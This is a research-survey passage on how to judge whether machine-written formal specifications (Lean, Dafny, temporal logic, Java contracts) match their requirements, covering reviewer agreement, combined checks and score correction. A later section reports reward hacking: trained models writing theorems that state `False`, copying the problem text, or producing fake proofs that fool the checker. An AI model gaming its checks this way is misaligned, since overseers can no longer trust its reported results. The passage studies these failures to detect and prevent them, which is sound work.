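Researchers usually test an automatic measure by comparing it with human labels. They used human verdicts to calculate the error rates of model judges, the precision of BEq+ and the accuracy of the Spec-Harness scores. People also decided which benchmark references were wrong. But the reviewers in these studies seldom wrote the requirement, so they had to interpret both the requirement and the formula, and could misread either.

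### Approving plans that lose the game

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on how measured quantities change over time. Each specification limited the blue team's plans in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw the starting position and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses, which makes the specification too weak.

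Participants each judged 30 specifications and got an average of 13.6 right (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. But half the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, even when the specifications allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, without checking whether every permitted plan wins. For someone about to rely on a specification, this bias is worse than a tendency to reject, because it produces false passes.

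Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident either way. Participants with more familiarity were modestly more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.28). Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation.

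The 45% figure shouldn't be applied to a Lean expert reading a textbook theorem, for example, because most participants had no training in formal methods, and they had to reason about the game as well as the formula. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. In the follow-up *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgments with active learning, a standard teaching method. Judging by the subtitle, "Even When Showing Your Work", the task remained hard.

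### What trained readers get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people with some training understand linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until". In the first of four rounds, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, and the researchers used the wrong answers to list likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested for these misconceptions in 57 more students, 29 researchers who had seen the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

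| Task | 57 students, wrong answers | 29 researchers, wrong answers | 11 students, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether a formula accepts a given sequence | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row is calculated from published counts of answers that showed a misconception, so it may miss some errors. Lucky guesses also improve the result, because the question has only two possible answers. Even so, people seem to judge one concrete behaviour more reliably than they read or write a formula.

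Readers had the most trouble with "until". "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 missed this. Others thought red had to go off when green came on. Writers most often left out an "always". For "if $x$ ever happens, $y$ holds from then on", they would write `always(x implies y)` instead of `always(x implies always(y))`. The shorter formula is too weak because it requires $y$ only at the moments when $x$ holds.

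Another formula required that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Several readers said that the light blinks forever. But the formula is also vacuously true if the light never comes on, a case these readers missed.

Some mismatches were sensible readings of the English. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues wanted a formula that is true if blue is on now or later, but some people also required blue to be off first. The researchers gave such answers a separate label, "reasonable variant", which they used 19 times. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon also connects errors in writing formulas with meaning that an English sentence implies but does not state.

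These studies used specifications that people had written or chosen. *SpecSyn* (2026) evaluated model-written ones by asking 17 graduate students to rate contracts for 14 C functions from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well the contracts captured the intended behaviour. The ratings for its generated contracts did not differ significantly from those for the reference contracts. This is weak evidence that the generated contracts were faithful. The study collected opinions without testing whether participants could find known faults, and people who tend to approve would rate good and slightly faulty contracts alike. Every competing system had produced a specification for each of these functions, so the functions may have been easy.

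### A contract that experts labelled strong

Expert reviewers can miss a fault in a contract of only two lines. The GPT-4 postcondition for the elements common to two arrays, which reviewers had labelled "strong", had this as its first clause:

`ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The second clause forbids repeats. The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the first clause says that everything in the result is in both arrays. It doesn't say that everything in both arrays is in the result. Take the arrays `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` and the wrong output `[2]`, which leaves out the 3:

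| $x$ | In the result? | In both arrays? | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | holds | holds |
| 2 | yes | yes | holds | holds |
| 3 | no | yes | holds | fails |
| 4 | no | no | holds | holds |

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. For $x=3$ the left side is false, so the clause holds and the contract accepts `[2]`. The corrected clause that Lahiri gives uses "if and only if":

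`ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The revised specification now rejects `[2]` as well as the empty list. The original is easy to approve because it reads like a description of the right answer, and every right answer satisfies it. A reviewer has to look for a *wrong* answer that satisfies it too. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also seem not to have done this.

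### How far expert reviewers agree

Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers with graduate training score the same Lean statements from 0 to 10, and counted a score of 9 or more as faithful. Pairs of reviewers reached the same verdict on 75.9% to 91.1% of the random sample of Aristotle's statements, but on only 69.6% to 74.6% of 69 statements that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had failed.

The second range is worse than it looks. If $a$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c$ is the rate expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

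$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

Two reviewers who each call a quarter of the statements faithful at random will agree 62.5% of the time, so an observed agreement rate of 72% gives a kappa of only about 0.25. The actual kappa values on the 69 statements ranged from 0.12 to 0.27.

The reviewers didn't simply differ in strictness:

| Reviewer | Agent's failed statements called faithful | Aristotle's statements called faithful |
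|---|---|---|
| A | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| B | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| C | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

Reviewer A was the most lenient on the first set and the strictest on the second, so no fixed adjustment for strictness would make the three reviewers agree.

The reviewers disagreed, for example, about an algebra exercise that asks for a proof that the map $x \mapsto (x, 1)$, from a group $G$ to the product $G \times H$, is an injective homomorphism. Lean's library already has an object for this map, whose type guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Aristotle's statement uses that object and asserts only that it is injective. The reviewers gave the statement 10, 7 and 6, while both model judges gave it 10. All the mathematics is present, so more careful reading won't settle the disagreement. The reviewers would need to agree in advance whether a property guaranteed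 by a type counts as stated.

Other splits come from oversights. The agent's false statement about matrix groups got scores of 10, 5 and 2. Taking a majority corrects many such errors, but not all. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements, including one that was false because it omitted the hypothesis $a \le b$.

The reported result also depends on the voting rule. A majority of reviewers confirmed 95.7% of the judges' passes on Aristotle's statements, but of the 44 passes that all three reviewers scored, only 32 (73%) got at least 9 from all three.

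All this limits how well human labels can test a measure. When two reviewers agreed on one of Aristotle's statements, the two-judge rule matched them 92.7% to 96.0% of the time, and the third reviewer matched them 80.0% to 97.6% of the time. On that sample, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Labels of this quality can't show much more than that, so a report of how often a measure agrees with people should also say how often the people agree with each other.

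### A usable review

The following procedure guards against the main problems:

1. Draw random samples of both the specifications that the measure passed and those it failed, and shuffle them together. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), an expert reviewed 138 translations that two model judges had passed and put 3 below the threshold. This suggests that false passes were rare among the passes, but it gives no information about false alarms.
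2. Hide which system wrote each specification, what the measure decided and what the other reviewers said.
3. Write a rubric, try it on a small batch and revise it until reviewers apply it alike. Greenman and colleagues' two coders went through eight rounds of labelling separately and then comparing notes. On a final test of 28 formulas, their labels for the type of error had a kappa of 0.91.
4. Have at least two people judge every item independently, with a third to settle splits. Keep the individual scores.
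5. Ask each reviewer for one behaviour that the specification accepts and one that it rejects. Greenman and colleagues think that a request like this might have prevented the mistake about the blinking light.
6. Let reviewers record that the requirement is ambiguous or defective, and have them write out the readings they see. Report these items separately.

The rubric should also have separate boxes for whether a specification compiles and whether it means the same as the requirement. One of Aristotle's outputs did not compile. Two reviewers followed the instructions and gave it 0, but the third gave it 10 because the mathematics looked right. Separate boxes would have removed that disagreement. A box for faulty requirements would have helped too, since Zhang and colleagues later flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context.

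*ProofLoom* (2026) describes a way to save expert time. One person and one model independently score each anonymized item on a seven-point rubric that two Lean experts wrote, and a second expert reads only the items on which the scores differ. If the person and the model make the same error, the second expert never sees it. Having that expert also read a random sample of the items on which the scores agree would show how often this happens.

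Because people readily approve specifications, it also helps to mix in a few with known faults. The share of these that reviewers pass estimates their false-pass rate. Reviewers should also work without help from a language model, because a reviewer who consults one may repeat its mistakes and make a model judge look more accurate than it is. Two of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, both co-authors of the paper, reported a small amount of such help.

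### Asking about behaviour instead of formulas

Someone who writes a requirement may be unable to read a formula but still know what the program should do in a particular case. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, uses this knowledge while generating code. A model writes several candidate programs and some tests. The system looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail, and asks the developer about them one at a time. The developer answers "yes", "no" or "undef" (for undefined), and the system discards the programs that fail the approved tests.

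Lahiri's example is a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The developer accepts `[2,3]` as the output for `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]`, but rejects `[2,2]` for `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]`. The rejection shows that the result shouldn't contain repeats, which the request didn't specify.

In a study of TiCoder, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with the tool, compared with 40% without it, and reported less mental effort when using it. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and measured how well people judged programs rather than how faithfully the approved tests specified what they intended.

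Cosler, Hahn and colleagues take a middle course in *nl2spec* (2023), a tool for temporal logic. A model splits the English sentence into fragments and translates each one, and the user can add, edit or delete these *sub-translations* instead of checking the whole formula at once. For "every request is eventually followed by a grant", one fragment might pair "eventually followed by a grant" with `eventually(grant)`. Short pieces are easier to check, but the user still has to read formulas, and correct pieces can combine into a wrong whole. Compare

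`always(request implies eventually(grant))`

with

`always(request) implies eventually(grant)`.

Both formulas contain the same fragment, but the second requires a grant only if there is a request at every moment, so a single moment without a request satisfies it.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, ask about behaviour alone. Their tool, ARTEMIS, has a model propose several formulas and then finds *distinguishing traces*, which are sequences of states that some candidates accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and this eliminates the candidates that disagree. The ambiguous sentence "the red light is on until the blue light comes on" shows how it could work. Here are three candidate readings and two traces:

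| Trace | Blue must come on, red may stay on | Blue must come on, red must go off | Blue need not come on, red may stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stays on forever, blue never comes on | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Red is on, then both stay on forever | accepts | rejects | accepts |

An author who rejects the first trace and accepts the second has chosen the first reading without seeing a formula. Accepting the first trace and rejecting the second rules out all three readings, so the model has to generate another.

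If every trace splits the remaining candidates evenly, choosing among $N$ candidates takes only about $\log_2 N$ answers, or four for 16 candidates. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier methods and, in the best case, 10.83 times less manual checking.

### What a few approved examples leave unchecked

The faulty Dafny contract is consistent with both of the developer's answers about shared elements. It accepts `[2,3]` for the first pair of lists and rejects `[2,2]` for the second because of the repeat. The two answers rule out a misunderstanding about repeats, but they don't reveal that the contract also accepts `[2]` for the first pair, because nobody asked the developer about that case.

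More questions of the same kind might not help, because these methods choose cases on which the candidates differ. If every candidate has the same fault, no question will expose it, and this is a real risk when one model writes all the candidates. Cases that people choose before seeing any candidate can expose a shared fault, although people can still forget a case. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes such a practice for Alloy, a language for modelling systems, in which domain experts help to define examples that the specification should accept and others that it should reject.

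The answers can also be wrong. If an author misjudges 5% of traces, and the errors are independent, four answers will all be right only about 81% of the time, and one wrong answer can eliminate the faithful candidate. Asking again about a few traces on which the surviving formula disagrees with every other candidate would catch some of these errors.

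## Combining the measures and correcting the reported score

Every measure, including a few approved examples, can miss a fault, so an evaluator will usually want more than one. Which measures to use depends on what is available besides the specification.

| What the evaluator has | What it makes possible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requirement | back-translation, a model judge, questions to the author about single cases | the judge misreads the requirement in the same way as the generator |
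| A reference implementation | right outputs, altered outputs, wrong programs | the reference has a bug, or settles a point that the requirement leaves open |
| A reference specification | proofs in both directions, with a search for counterexamples | the reference is wrong, or the proof is too hard to find |

Compile checks and vacuity checks need none of these, so they belong in every row, as does human review of a sample.

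### What to run first

If an evaluator stops at the first failure, the order of the checks affects the cost. Suppose check 1 costs $c_1$ per specification and fails a share $r_1$ of them, and check 2 costs $c_2$ and fails a share $r_2$. If the two checks fail specifications independently, running check 1 first costs $c_1 + (1-r_1)c_2$ on average. This is the cheaper order when

$$\frac{c_1}{r_1} < \frac{c_2}{r_2}.$$

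A text check for missing postconditions and changed code takes almost no compute, and it would reject 25.7% of the verified Java contracts that Misu and colleagues collected. Running it first avoids many proof attempts of up to 300 seconds each. A sensible default is to start with compile and text checks, then run random tests and search for a trivial program that meets the specification. Proofs and judge calls come next, followed by human review.

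Stopping early makes sense only when a failure is strong evidence. If a specification accepts an output that is known to be wrong, no further measure is needed. A prover's timeout or a judge's low grade is much weaker evidence, so the specification should then go to another measure or a person. Running every check on a small random sample of specifications is also worthwhile, because an evaluator who always stops early never learns which checks are redundant.

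### What a second measure adds

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of unfaithful specifications that two measures pass, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the shares of faithful ones that they fail. If a specification has to pass both, the combined error rates $m$ and $f$ satisfy

$$m \le \min(m_1, m_2), \qquad \max(f_1, f_2) \le f \le f_1 + f_2.$$

Requiring a specification to pass both measures cannot increase the false-pass rate $m$ or decrease the false-alarm rate $f$. If both measures miss the same errors, $m$ stays the same, but $f$ may still rise. The second measure therefore needs to fail for different reasons than the first, which is more likely if it uses a different method than if it is another language model with a similar prompt.

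*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines four checks on Lean statements. One model judge reads the statement directly, and another compares a back-translation of it with the source. A numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sampled points, and a vacuity check looks for statements that are trivial or have contradictory hypotheses. A statement passes only if no check flags it. The table compares this combination with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, using counts calculated from the published rates. Mei and Douglas assembled FLMF, a set of statements about special functions, and the second set comes from Zhang and colleagues.

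| Dataset | Measure | Unfaithful statements passed | Faithful statements failed | Unfaithful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 32 of 182 | 15.7% |
| FLMF | all checks | 5 of 289 | 82 of 182 | 4.8% |
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.5 | 10 of 106 | 28 of 245 | 4.4% |
| Textbook statements | all checks | 3 of 106 | 94 of 245 | 1.9% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 | 26 of 204 | 13 of 163 | 14.8% |
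| ProofNet | all checks | 14 of 204 | 24 of 163 | 9.2% |

On FLMF, the extra checks removed 23 false passes and added 50 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the share of statements that are wrong, which is more than half on FLMF. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would pass about 742 faithful statements and 10 unfaithful ones. The full set of checks would pass about 495 faithful statements and 2 unfaithful ones, losing nearly 250 faithful statements to stop 8 unfaithful ones. Someone building a library that others will rely on might accept that loss, especially if people review the flagged statements instead of discarding them, but someone estimating a system's accuracy should not.

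The vacuity check caught an error in one FLMF statement that every model judge and trained scorer in the comparison missed. The source lists the zeros of a certain function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumes that their real parts increase. No list of all the zeros has that property, so the hypotheses contradict each other. The check replaced the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition, and the finished proof still compiled, so the proof did not depend on the conclusion. This error led Mei and Douglas to add the check, and they built part of FLMF from their system's past errors, so the FLMF results probably favour their method.

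Many of the apparent false alarms on the textbook statements are not really mistakes. Mei and Douglas had experts review the flagged statements that the dataset labels as correct, of which there were more than 90, and the experts found only 35 to be false alarms. Most of the others had a defect in the textbook statement itself. One exercise concerns the Taylor series at 0 of a function $f$ with $f(0) \ne 0$. If $T_m(z)$ is the sum of the terms up to $z^m$, the exercise claims that a single constant $C$ satisfies

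$$\left|1 - \frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right| \le C|z|^{m+1}$$

for every $m$ and every $z$ in the unit disk. For $f(z)=e^z$ and $m=1$, $T_1(z)$ is $1+z$, so the claim becomes $|z| \le C|z|^2$, which fails for small $z$. The Lean version translates the exercise accurately, and only the numerical check flagged it. The flag is a false alarm if the question is whether the translation matches the text, but not if the question is whether it matches what the textbook's author meant to claim.

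The value of an extra check also varies by dataset. On the textbook statements, the numerical and vacuity checks flagged 44 statements that the two language-model checks missed. On ProofNet they flagged only 5 such statements, because the models had already flagged almost everything the numerical check caught.

### Correcting a pass rate

When people have audited a sample of a measure's verdicts, an evaluator can use the audit to correct the score. Zhang and colleagues' agent wrote 227 statements. The two judges passed 131 and failed 67, and the other 29 didn't compile, so the reported score is 57.7%. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 sampled passes, and a majority of three reviewers judged 13 of the 67 failures faithful. The estimated number of faithful statements is

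$$131 \times \frac{67}{70} + 13 + 0 \approx 138,$$

or 61% of 227. The zero stands for the statements that didn't compile.

For a rough interval, only the first term needs sampling error, because the reviewers read every failure. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 88.1% to 98.5% for the share of passes that are faithful, which puts the total between 128 and 142 statements. The expert had already found three unfaithful passes, so the total can't exceed 141. The interval for the corrected score therefore runs from about 57% to 62%. It includes the reported 57.7%, so the audit suggests, but does not establish, that the judges' score is too low.

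The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The 70 sampled passes represent all 131. The sample was random and matched the mix of subjects, so this is reasonable.
- A statement that doesn't compile is unfaithful. This suits someone who wants usable Lean code, but it counts a correct idea with a syntax error as a complete failure.
- The human labels are right.

The third assumption is the weakest. The three reviewers judged 22, 18 and 8 of the failures faithful. Using one reviewer's labels instead of the majority's gives an estimate of 65%, 63% or 59%, so the choice of reviewer affects the estimate about as much as sampling error does. Lean later showed that 2 of the 13 "faithful" failures were wrong, which lowers the estimate to 60%.

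An evaluator shouldn't use the agent's audit results to correct another system's score. The judge, GPT-5.2, passed 189 of GPT-6 Astra's statements and failed 25 that compiled. If 95.7% of the passes and 19.4% of the failures are faithful, as in the agent's audit, Astra's score falls from 83.3% to about 82%. But the review of Astra's failures attributed only 1 of the 25 to a translation error, so the correction should have raised the score. Astra errs much less often than the agent, so a smaller share of the statements the judge fails contain real errors.

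The judge's own error rates are safer to carry over. If a judge passes a share $a$ of the compiling statements, fails a share $f$ of the faithful ones and passes a share $m$ of the unfaithful ones, the share that is faithful is

$$s = \frac{a - m}{1 - f - m}.$$

With the agent's estimated rates of 9.4% for both $f$ and $m$, Astra's 189 passes out of 214 compiling statements give $s \approx 97\%$, or about 92% of all 227 statements. This at least moves the score in the right direction, but a fresh audit is better. The corrected score is only a guess, because the rates come from the two-judge rule, and a judge may make different mistakes on a newer system's statements.

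### When the score becomes a target

These corrections assume that nobody has optimized the generator against the measure. Once the score becomes a training reward, a filter or feedback to an agent, the generator's output shifts toward whatever passes, including errors the measure misses. Li and colleagues add that false alarms also do harm because they penalize a model for valid rewordings.

Choosing among several attempts has this effect even without training. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately altered ProofNet statements, and the judge rejected 79.7% of them. If a system makes eight unfaithful attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge rejects all eight is $0.797^8$, or 16%, so at least one passes 84% of the time.

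Huang and colleagues then trained models to write Lean statements, giving a reward of 1 if a statement compiled and a judge found it consistent with the problem, and 0 otherwise. They also tried removing each half of the reward:

| Reward during training | What the model learned to write | Compiles | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling only | a theorem that just states `False` | 100% | 0% |
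| Judge only | the English problem, copied into the output | 0.3% | 74.7% |

Each check alone was easy to exploit, but the two exploits were so different that requiring both checks removed them. Other errors remained. In a sample output from training with both checks, the theorem assumes that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false and makes the theorem vacuous.

To look for less obvious exploits, Huang and colleagues had people review about 100 compiling statements from the trained model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing system trained without this reward.

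| System | People passed | Qwen2.5-7B passed |
|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% |
| Model trained with the reward | 38.8% | 50.4% |

The judge overstates both systems' scores by about 12 points, so the trained model's lead is nearly the same under human review. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. The comparison is good evidence that the trained model is better than RAutoformalizer, but it is a weak test for hacking. The training reward came from a different judge, DeepSeek-V3, and the comparison can't show whether the model learned to exploit it. The comparison also doesn't include the same model before training, and samples of 100 are too small to reveal a change of a few points. A better test would have people label statements generated before and after training, then compare the training judge's false-pass rate on each set.

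*ReForm* (2025) uses the same two-part reward and adds another for accurate criticism of the model's own drafts. The added reward penalizes the model for labeling a faulty draft as faithful, but a model still judges whether the criticism is accurate.

*AIProver* replaces the judge with a proof-based comparison to a reference theorem and also rewards the model for proving its statement:

| Match with the reference | Reward without a complete proof | Reward with a complete proof |
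|---|---|---|
| Neither direction | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| One direction | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both directions | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A model gets a higher reward for proving a theorem that matches in only one direction (0.60) than for stating the right theorem without proving it (0.50). If the right theorem is hard to prove, the model can score higher by proving a weaker one. Giving no credit for a proof unless the statement matches in both directions would remove this incentive, but the model would then get less guidance early in training.

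Other kinds of task provide clearer cases of exploitation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a Lean prover learned during training to write fake proofs that satisfied the evaluation software. The developers wrote a stricter checker that examines the structure of each proof, then resumed training from an earlier point with the repaired reward, which largely stopped the cheating. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge favoured certain keywords, and an automatic prompt optimizer exploited this by adding a preamble full of them to every answer. Judges also need to be tested on held-out cases, as the systems they score do. The developers had tuned this judge on 15 cases, where it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

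### Feedback to coding agents

Misu and colleagues first used an optimizer to revise prompts for GPT-4o based only on the verifier's results and error messages. This improved the weakest prompt, but no revised prompt led to more verified contracts than the best handwritten one.

They then gave coding agents the four Spec-Harness scores. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent that Misu and colleagues built for this purpose, ran with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent wrote contracts for 120 Java methods from each of two benchmarks, once with only the verifier and once with both the verifier and the scores. It could make ten tool calls per method and was told to submit when the postcondition's acceptance and rejection scores both reached 0.75. The final scores came from input-output pairs that the agents never saw. A contract is "adequate" if it verifies, leaves the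 code unchanged and reaches 0.75 on both the acceptance and rejection scores for its postcondition.

| Agent | Benchmark | Adequate, without and with scores | Verified, without and with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
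| Codex | FormalBench | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

The share of adequate contracts rose in all six comparisons, by 3 to 16 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Judged by the verification rate alone, the feedback would have seemed harmful. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and in 37 tasks Claude Code submitted a contract that met the score target but didn't verify.

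The unseen pairs rule out the simplest exploit, writing a contract that fits only the pairs used for feedback. They don't rule out exploiting the measure's general weaknesses, because the same reference program and the same rules for altering outputs produced both the feedback pairs and the unseen ones. An agent could learn to reject outputs that are off by 1 or 2 and still accept more realistic errors. Scoring the contracts on wrong programs written by people or models would test this. Codex also improved the precondition scores, which its instructions didn't ask it to raise. This is some evidence that it wrote better contracts rather than just meeting the target.

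### Filtering training data

*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) describes SAFE, which scores Verus specifications on correct and altered test cases and uses the scores to filter its training data. Lahiri reports that training on data filtered this way gave 3.6 times GPT-4o's accuracy at proving Rust programs correct. That figure compares a specially trained system with a general model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. It also measures success at writing proofs, not whether the specifications were faithful.

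More false alarms are acceptable in a filter than in an evaluation, because a false alarm only removes a usable specification from the training data, while a false pass trains the model on an incorrect one. But the discarded specifications may not be a random sample. If a prover fails mostly on long or unusual statements, the filter will skew the training set toward short, conventional ones. Comparing the length and subject of the specifications before and after filtering would reveal this.

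Whether the score serves as a reward, a filter or feedback, at least one measure should be reserved for the final evaluation. A measure with fixed rules for accepting a proof, such as SemantEq, suits this purpose because a stronger prover can find more equivalences without loosening those rules.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a score, and correct it if necessary, only if the report includes:

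- the acceptance score and the rejection score, separately for preconditions and postconditions where both exist.
- the denominator of every rate, including whether it counts attempts that failed to compile or verify, and how many attempts the system had at each task.
- the number of undecided cases, and the score with all of them counted as passes and then as failures.
- the source of the wrong examples, such as altered outputs, mutants, a model's natural mistakes or human submissions.
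- the audit sample: how the evaluator drew it from both passes and failures, how many people read each item, how often they agreed, and how many requirements they found defective.
- the judge's exact version, prompt, cutoff and reasoning setting, along with the versions of the prover and its library.
- whether the generator had access to the measure, or to anything derived from it, during training or while writing the specification.
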